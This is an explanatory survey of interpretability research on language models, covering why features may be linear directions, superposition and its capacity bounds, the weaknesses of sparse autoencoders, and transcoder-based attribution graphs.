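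In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to turn the intuition into a theorem. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the OV circuits of attention heads and the unembedding. Suppose one vector $w$ reads a feature correctly in every context. Changing the activation in directions orthogonal to $w$ doesn't affect the reading, so the information $w$ reads lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

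That is correct, but the theorem covers only features that a linear map can decode, and we wanted to explain why a model's features would be decodable this way. A linear channel can also carry a feature that isn't linearly readable. In the example with questions, a head could copy both $x$ and $y$ to another position, where an MLP layer could then measure the length.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model developed a regular structure that the probe could read. So in this small task, training without a linear output layer allowed linear structure but didn't reliably produce it.

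Showing that transformers can use linear representations is easier than showing that training would produce them. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that parses sentences of an artificial grammar and represents the grammar's symbols in low-dimensional subspaces. The construction sets the weights by hand, so we can't infer from it what training would produce.

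### What the output layer guarantees

At the last layer, some linear structure follows exactly from the softmax, which makes $P(y \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)}$. As before, $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding row of token $y$. If we divide the probabilities of two tokens, their shared denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm gives the equation that Park and colleagues used for "queen" and "king":

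$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)$$

The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore a linear function of the final vector, so each pair of tokens has its own direction. This is true of "queen" and "teaspoon" as well as "queen" and "king", and it holds even in an untrained model.

For gender to have one direction, the pairs have to agree. Suppose that in every text, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are $\beta$ times those of "woman" over "man". Subtracting one equation from the other gives

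$$\lambda(x) \cdot \Big[\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) - \beta\,\big(\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } x$$

The vector in square brackets is at right angles to every final vector. If the final vectors span the whole space, that vector must be zero, so the two differences are parallel. If they don't, the differences are parallel only within the part of the space that affects the logits.

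Real text doesn't quite satisfy this assumption. In chess, players capture queens but never kings, so "She captured the black" makes "queen" more likely than "king" without making "woman" more likely than "man". Suppose a text about a female ruler has the final vector (1, 0) and log-odds of 2 for both pairs, while the chess text has the final vector (0, 1) and log-odds of 3 for "queen" over "king" and 0 for "woman" over "man". The word differences must then be (2, 3) for "queen" minus "king" and (2, 0) for "woman" minus "man", with a cosine similarity of only 0.55. This is one reason to expect the differences to share a direction only approximately, as they do in the tests on LLaMA-2.

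### What gradient descent adds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether concepts could still have a single direction when the log-odds don't match. They assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts generates the text. Each token corresponds to one complete setting of the concepts, and a context fixes some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

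Their first theorem resembles the derivation above. If the odds for gender are the same in every context that leaves gender open, all the gender differences are parallel within the subspace that these contexts span. This assumption holds when the concepts are independent, but it would require the same odds for monarchs as for nurses. And if both genders are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the differences have no component in that subspace and the theorem does not determine their direction.

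Their second argument uses the contexts that do fix gender. In a context that calls for a female word, "king" should have a probability of zero, but a softmax can only approach zero. The model can always lower its loss a little more by making its vectors longer. Let $f_1$ be the vector of a context that fixes the concept as female, $f_0$ that of a context that fixes it as male, and $\Delta_c$ the female-minus-male difference for word pair $c$. Jiang and colleagues study the loss

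$$L = \sum_c \left(e^{-\Delta_c \cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta_c \cdot f_0}\right)$$

With the context vectors held fixed, the optimization problem is the same for every word pair. Gradient descent makes all the $\Delta_c$ grow without limit in the same direction, so their starting points matter less and less.

For example, suppose $f_1$ = (1, 1) and $f_0$ = (−1, 1), and the differences for two word pairs start in opposite directions, at (0, 2) and (0, −1). With small training steps, the differences are about (5, 0.02) and (5, −0.01) by the time their first entries reach 5. They now point in almost the same direction, although the loss has no term that compares them.

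If training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the differences between word vectors also align with $f_1 - f_0$. The concept's reading and writing directions are then the same, though in general they can differ.

These theorems describe a simplified part of training. The loss covers one concept and two contexts, the alignment is complete only in the limit of infinite training, and the context vectors are free parameters rather than outputs of a transformer. A real model also has to learn many contexts at once, and some of them can pull a word pair in other directions, as the chess text does.

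Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with three to seven concepts, whose dependencies and probabilities they chose at random. The matching log-odds condition generally fails for such data, but the differences for the same concept still had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, both among tokens and among contexts. The structure remained when they left out some contexts or trained with Adam.

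They then took passages from books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and compared the average difference between LLaMA-2-7B's final vectors for the two languages with the directions from word pairs. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, though much less than in the simulations. This is weak evidence for the role of gradient descent, because any model that predicts Spanish after Spanish would show some alignment, however it was trained. A Spanish passage makes Spanish words more likely than a French passage does, so by the log-odds equation, the difference between the passages' vectors must have a positive dot product with the difference between the words' vectors.

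Saurez and colleagues found that linear structure often failed to appear under gradient descent, and they present this as a challenge to this account. But their experiment removed the linear output layer that Jiang and colleagues' theorems assume. The two results are compatible if linear structure depends on both the output layer and training.

### Frequency in the training data

Researchers explained the arithmetic of older word vectors in a similar way, using how often words occur near each other. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

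$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose training makes the dot product of the vectors for $w$ and $c$ approximate their PMI. Then for any neighbouring word $c$,

$$\big(\text{emb}(\text{queen}) - \text{emb}(\text{king})\big) \cdot \text{emb}(c) \approx \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{queen})}{P(c \mid \text{king})}$$

In a simple model of word embeddings, the dot product of a neighbouring word's vector with the difference between the "queen" and "king" vectors is the natural log of how many times as common that neighbour is near "queen" as near "king". This is zero for "throne" if it is equally common near both, and about 1.4 for "her" if it is four times as common near "queen". If "woman" and "man" have the same ratios for every neighbour, their difference has the same dot products, so the two differences match. Jiang and colleagues note that several older theories of word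 embeddings also rest on matching probability ratios.

Such theories explain why a relation could be linear, but not why only some relations are. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether frequency in the pretraining data explains the difference. They studied OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city.

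For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with one linear map plus a constant:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the middle-layer vector of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and $o$ is the final vector, from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". They estimated $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. Their main measure, *causality*, is how often they could use the map to edit the subject's vector so that the model gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar".

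"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" counts how often the subject and object of a fact, such as France and Paris, occur in the same training sequence, searching about two trillion tokens for the OLMo models. It compares these counts with causality, which is how often editing the subject's representation, using a linear approximation of the relation, changes the model's answer to the intended object. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints, it didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

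Lee and colleagues give country and capital as an example of a relation frequent enough to be linear, and company and chief executive as one that isn't. A model can know a relation without representing it linearly. For example, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average.

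Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing that would require retraining models on altered data. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, and the study covered only about two dozen relations. The correlation was 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit and its colour, although co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often a text expresses these. The result concerns a map from subjects to objects, so we can't directly infer from it when a model represents a feature such as sentiment as a direction.

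### Do models with the same outputs share linear properties?

If linear structure depended on accidents of training, two models with identical outputs might have different linear structure. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen.

Start with two models, A and B, whose final vectors have the same width $d$ and which give every token the same probability after every text. Their log-odds are then equal too. Pick a reference token and $d$ others, and put the differences between their unembedding vectors and the reference token's into the rows of a matrix, $G_A$ for one model and $G_B$ for the other. For every text $x$,

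$$G_A\, \lambda_A(x) = G_B\, \lambda_B(x)$$

If $G_A$ is invertible, then $\lambda_A(x) = G_A^{-1} G_B\, \lambda_B(x)$, so a single matrix converts B's final vectors into A's. This conversion matrix is invertible if A's final vectors span the whole space. An invertible linear map keeps parallel differences parallel and lets a probe for one model be converted into a probe for the other. So if differences are parallel in one model, or a probe works there, the same is true in the other.

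Earlier work had established this case, and Marconato and colleagues extended it to models of different widths and to vectors that don't span the whole space. The guarantee then covers only the parts of the vectors that affect the logits. For example, if every unembedding vector has a zero in its third entry, a model can store anything in the third entry of its final vector, including a very non-linear function of the text. Two word differences that are parallel in one model may then be parallel in the other only within the part that affects the logits.

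The theorem explains why different models might share a linear property, but not why they have it at all. If models predicted a body of text perfectly, the theorem would imply that the linear properties of their last layer follow from the text's statistics. Real models don't predict text perfectly, and they often use different vocabularies.

Marconato and colleagues also point out that plots of real models' vectors often show parallel differences even when the parts that don't affect the output have not been removed. If those parts were strongly distorted, they would dominate the plots. So training or architecture seems to keep the vectors more regular than the outputs require.

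### From the last layer to the middle

These theorems about log-odds all concern the final vector, so they don't resolve the mismatch with experiments that Lee and colleagues point out. In studies they cite, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. Another study found that layer 15 of a 28-layer model was best for features including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

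The derivation fails in the middle because the remaining layers aren't linear. If $h$ is a middle-layer vector and $F$ is everything the later layers do to it, the log-odds are

$$F(h) \cdot \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)$$

They are linear in $F(h)$ but not in $h$. In principle, a model could use a nonlinear code in its middle layers and have later layers convert it to a linear one, without changing any output.

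The residual stream partly links the middle layers to the output, since what a middle layer writes persists and contributes directly to the logits. But we would then expect linear structure to grow steadily towards the final layer, not to peak halfway. The theorems and the experiments may also be about different features. The final vector has to distinguish possible next tokens, while a property such as truthfulness may matter mostly for working out which token comes next. A model could stop representing truthfulness clearly after using it for this. That might explain why probes get worse in late layers, but not why the feature was linear in the middle layers.

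The architectural argument is the only one of these explanations that applies directly to the middle layers, because every attention layer has OV circuits. Saurez and colleagues predict that the vector for a word such as "France" points in the same direction as the France feature in other contexts, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this on the outputs of individual heads throughout LLaMA3-8B. In 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset, the vector for a category's name was closer to examples of that category than to examples of others. This is a much weaker result than the theory's prediction that the vectors are proportional. We would expect it from any representation that places related phrases near each other, whether or not each concept has its own direction.

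## How can the residual stream carry more features than it has dimensions?

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own such direction, the residual stream could represent no more than 4,096 features. That seems too few. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

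A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This causes *interference*, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The extra features can be worth the interference if features are *sparse*, meaning each is rarely active.

### How much noise does overlap add?

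Random directions are nearly perpendicular when the number of dimensions $d$ is large. Given two random vectors of length one, we can rotate the space so that the first becomes (1, 0, …, 0), which doesn't change their dot product. The dot product is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's entries add up to 1, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The dot product therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for $d$ = 4,096.

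Now suppose we read feature $i$ with its own direction $f_i$ while $k$ other features are active at strength 1:

$$f_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i \cdot f_j$$

Some of the $k$ overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Their squares add up to $k/d$ on average, so the noise has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $k = 100$ other active features and $d = 4096$ dimensions, this is about 0.16. Quadrupling $k$ doubles the noise.

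Whether noise of 0.16 is tolerable depends on how many features the model has to read. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution, as sums of many small terms usually do, and a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. The last column shows how many of a million absent features would wrongly count as present.

| Other active features | Typical noise | False alarms per million |
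|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

With 100 active features, a linear reading is quite reliable for any single feature, but a list of every feature that seems to be present would contain more false entries than true ones. Random directions are only a baseline, and training can improve on them by putting features that often occur together at right angles to each other, as Elhage and colleagues observed in some of their toy models.

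### A toy model of superposition

Researchers had speculated about superposition before, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks in 2022. They wanted to know whether a network would learn to store many features in a few dimensions and recover them. Most later work starts from their account.

The input is a list of made-up features $z$. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild it:

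$$h = W z, \qquad \hat{z} = \max(0,\; W^{\top} h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the same column also reads it. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_{z} \sum_i I_i\,(z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2$$

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. One option is to store the first feature and ignore the second. Another is to store both in opposite directions, with $W$ = (1, −1) and no bias:

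| Features | Stored value | Rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | (0, 0.3) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the reading for the other is negative, and the non-linear step sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present.

The better option depends on how often both features are present at once. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the second feature be $I$ times as important as the first. Storing the features in opposite directions gives a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$, averaged over their random values. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average gives a loss of $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If both features are equally important and each is present 10% of the time, the losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing the dimension is far better. If each is present 90% of the time,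 the losses are 0.27 and 0.10, so sharing is worse. The losses are equal at $p$ = 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 0.16, because it also causes errors in the more important feature.

Larger toy models behaved similarly. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important a dimension each and ignored the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The switch between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension was abrupt, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics.

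The non-linear step is essential. Without it, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. With this tradeoff, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile, and the linear network always kept only the most important ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares linear and non-linear decoders for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the non-linear decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

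Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the networks shared neurons between features and so handled more features than they had neurons.

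### What the toy model leaves open

These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in language models. The researchers chose the features, made them independent of one another, and trained the network to reconstruct all of them. In a language model, nobody specifies the features in advance, the features are correlated, and the model is trained only to predict tokens. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks, and they were especially doubtful that the pentagons and other geometric shapes would.

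Their main evidence from real networks was *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. But Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when features are exactly at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. This objection matters even more for the residual stream, where we had little reason to expect single coordinates to have meanings.

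Training affects superposition too, along with the sparsity and importance of features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the weight decay changed how much superposition developed in toy models with 1,000 features. So even if we knew how sparse the features of language were, we couldn't infer from that alone how much superposition a given model has.

### How many features fit?

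In their February 2026 paper, Garg and colleagues calculated how much superposition is possible in principle. They used their distinction between linear representation (an activation is a sum of feature vectors) and linear accessibility (a dot product recovers each feature). They asked how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs for $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, if at most $k$ features are non-zero at once and every reading must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

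If features only have to be represented linearly, and we may read them in any way we like, the answer comes from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Up to a constant factor, it is enough to have

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

The reading method is to pick, from all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This recovers the features exactly, but it requires solving an optimisation problem rather than computing a dot product.

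Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility is more demanding. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a layer needs at least

$$d = \Omega_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\, \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions, and

$$d = O_{\varepsilon}\!\left(k^2 \log m\right)$$

are enough. Here $\Omega$ marks a lower limit and $O$ an upper one, both up to a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which holds when there are many more features than $k^3$.

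The upper bound comes from applying the noise table's arithmetic to the worst case. If all overlaps are smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can't shift a reading by more than $\varepsilon$, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the worst case grows like $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it constant requires $d$ to grow with $k^2$. The typical noise, $\sqrt{k/d}$, stays constant if $d$ grows only in proportion to $k$.

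To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues must show that no arrangement with fewer dimensions works, even if a feature's reading and writing directions differ. They put the dot product of every reading vector with every feature vector in a matrix, whose rank can't exceed $d$. By a 2003 theorem of Alon's, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So with too few dimensions, any large enough group of features must include two that interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Such pairs must then be so common that some reading vector responds this strongly to at least $2k$ other features. Some $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, so when only those $k$ are active, the error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

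The number of features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. By Garg and colleagues' calculation for random vectors, it is possible to choose up to

$$m \approx e^{\,d\mu^2/4}$$

directions with no overlap larger than $\mu$. For $d$ = 4,096 and $\mu$ = 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions, and doubling the width to 8,192 squares the number to about 780 million. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 at the original width gives about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

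But this count assumes that the number of active features stays fixed. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, random directions guarantee readings within 0.5 of the true value only if at most 4 features are active. For 100 active features, the same construction needs 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the average number that are active. Elhage and colleagues derive from compressed sensing that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although there can be many features per dimension when features are very sparse.

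These guarantees cover every possible combination of $k$ features. A language model has to do well only on combinations that occur in text, and the noise table suggests that 4,096 dimensions can handle 25 or even 50 active features if their overlaps are random. So the quadratic bound limits what can be guaranteed, but a trained model might exceed it and be wrong on a few unusual inputs.

Adding a bias and a non-linear step, as the toy model does, doesn't avoid the bound. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same limit for the easier task of deciding whether each feature is present. The toy model had a lower average error, but it still failed when both features were present.

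A model must also compute with the features it stores. The next layer has a limited number of neurons, each of which reads only one direction, so it can't extract an exponential number of features one by one. Shi and colleagues describe results from 2024 showing that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. Overlapping directions also produce "interference weights" (Olah, Turner and Conerly, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025), which complicate the analysis of a model's weights.

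### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few feature vectors from a large collection, we could try to recover that collection from the activations alone. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this purpose. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list $a$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

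The entries of $a$ are the SAE's *latents*. There are often 16 to 64 times as many as the activation has dimensions, but training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents or large values. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. For example, a *TopK* SAE keeps only the $K$ largest latent values on each token, and *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens.

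Each latent has a row of encoder weights for detecting a feature and a column of decoder weights for writing it back. Researchers usually mean the decoder column when they refer to a learned "feature direction". They then look at the texts that activate the latent most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common, often with the help of another language model.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term is tied to what the model represents. The sparsity term expresses a guess about what features are like. If the guess is wrong, training can favour latents that don't correspond to the model's features.

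### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when an SAE has several narrow latents in place of a broad one. For example, it may have one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), making the SAE larger makes the splitting worse.

*Feature absorption* leaves gaps in what a general latent covers. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for female names such as "Mary", "Lily" and "Jane". If another latent specialises in "Lily", the general one tends to cover every female name except "Lily".

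This lowers the loss. Suppose the model represents "female name" as (1, 0) and whatever is specific to "Lily" as (0, 1). The activation for "Lily" is then (1, 1).

| Latents active on "Lily" | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty (divided by λ) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) at 1 and (0, 1) at 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) at 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one latent instead of two, so it has a lower penalty. The "Lily" latent has absorbed the "female name" direction, so someone who uses the general latent to detect female names will miss "Lily". The penalty can also produce a single latent for two independent features that often occur together.

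*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that many latents can be approximated as sparse combinations of a smaller set of more basic ones, which it calls meta-latents. So the size of an SAE partly determines how finely it divides up the activations, and we can't count a model's features by counting latents.

Researchers are trying to fix these problems by changing the training. *C²R* (2026), for example, treats splitting and absorption as two degrees of the same error, in which several latents share one feature's direction, and penalizes this sharing. This may give cleaner latents, but such penalties also add more assumptions about what the features should look like.

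### Testing SAEs on known features

We don't know the true features of real models, so we can't check whether an SAE has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity.

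When all features were equally common, three of the four designs they tested explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, if we count a feature as found when some decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as we would expect in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

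Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic test, with correlated features, would be even harder than theirs. But their test may be harder than a real model in one respect, because its linear readings may be noisier. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical noise on a linear reading is about 0.45. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose stream has 2,304 dimensions, 160 active features with random directions would give only 0.26. The results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, but we can't infer from them what share of a real model's features it finds.

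### Random directions and random models

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which one part was random. Their most successful baseline started with random decoder columns and kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value. The table shows their main comparison between normal SAEs and these baselines.

| Measure | Normal SAE | Baseline |
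|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are close, but a vector kept near its random starting point can still change considerably. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in an orthogonal direction, while random vectors in this space typically overlap by only 0.02. Fixing the decoder columns completely reduced explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so learning the directions does help on these two measures. But the completely fixed version sometimes matched the normal SAE at recognising concepts. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance. It presents its results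 as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAEs trained on the random models had latents that were about as easy to describe, and reconstructions about as good, as those trained on the original models. When they replaced the embedding of each token with new random noise every time the token occurred, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

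The latents themselves differed, though. Those from random models tended to respond to a single token, in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared latents from the trained Pythia-70m model with those from a randomised one and found only small similarities.

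Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random layers largely preserve. An SAE that finds single-token latents in a random model could then be describing that model correctly. But the usual scores don't distinguish structure the model learned from structure already in its input.

Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those with the standard loss, although TopK had best recovered known features in the artificial data.

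### What SAEs can tell us about the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues list sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among the methods that assume the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of directions, so it produces such a description whether or not the model works that way. An accurate and readable description is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, especially since partly random SAEs and random models score nearly as well.

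SAE failures are weak evidence against the hypothesis for a similar reason. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations by summing feature vectors, and most of the SAEs still missed most of the features. When an SAE leaves 15% of a real model's variance unexplained, the missing part could consist of rare linear features that it didn't learn, features that need several dimensions, or something that isn't linear. Low agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is also ambiguous, because if a model has far more than 131,000 features, two SAEs could each find real ones and overlap by only 30%.

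Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. A stronger claim about a particular latent needs evidence beyond the SAE's own scores, such as a predictable change in the model's behaviour when researchers steer with that latent.

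## Can a model's algorithm be read from its weights?

If activations are sums of feature vectors, and components affect one another only by adding to the residual stream, then the direct effect of one feature on another is a virtual weight. This weight is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction that reads the second. A full table of these weights would describe the model's algorithm for all inputs. To build one, researchers have to account for the MLP layers, which transform features nonlinearly, and then work out which weights matter.

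### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features before and after an MLP layer, but it doesn't give fixed weights connecting the earlier features to the later ones. A feature's effect on a neuron's output depends on the neuron's other inputs, and each feature usually involves many neurons, so its effect on a later feature changes from one text to the next.

A *transcoder* avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP layer with a wider layer that has few active units. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and produces a prediction $\text{TC}(x)$ of the layer's output. With $z_i$ for the activation of feature $i$, the training loss is

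$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each transcoder feature $i$ reads the stream with a row $e_i$ of the encoder and writes to it with a column $d_i$ of the decoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that it directly contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a feature $j$ in a later layer. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product, which is the virtual weight, doesn't.

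The same calculation works for token embeddings. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without running the model on any text, Dunefsky and colleagues could guess from these tokens that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder features were judged interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests the methods more strictly, on a model whose own neurons encode specific concepts and so can serve as the right answers. Transcoders recovered these neurons better than SAEs did, but still only roughly. With eight active features per token, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's writing direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for transcoders and 0.46 for SAEs.

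### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model arrive at particular outputs. In its *cross-layer transcoders*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

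For a given prompt, they make three changes to the model:

1. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features.
2. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a fixed error term at each layer and position.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values from the original run.

The only non-linear steps left are those inside the transcoder features. Write $a_s$ for the activation of a source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ for its weight to a target feature, summed over all routes through the stream and the frozen heads' OV circuits. The target's input is then

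$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The nodes of an *attribution graph* are the active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and its edges are the terms of these sums. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. One computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Features in between act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

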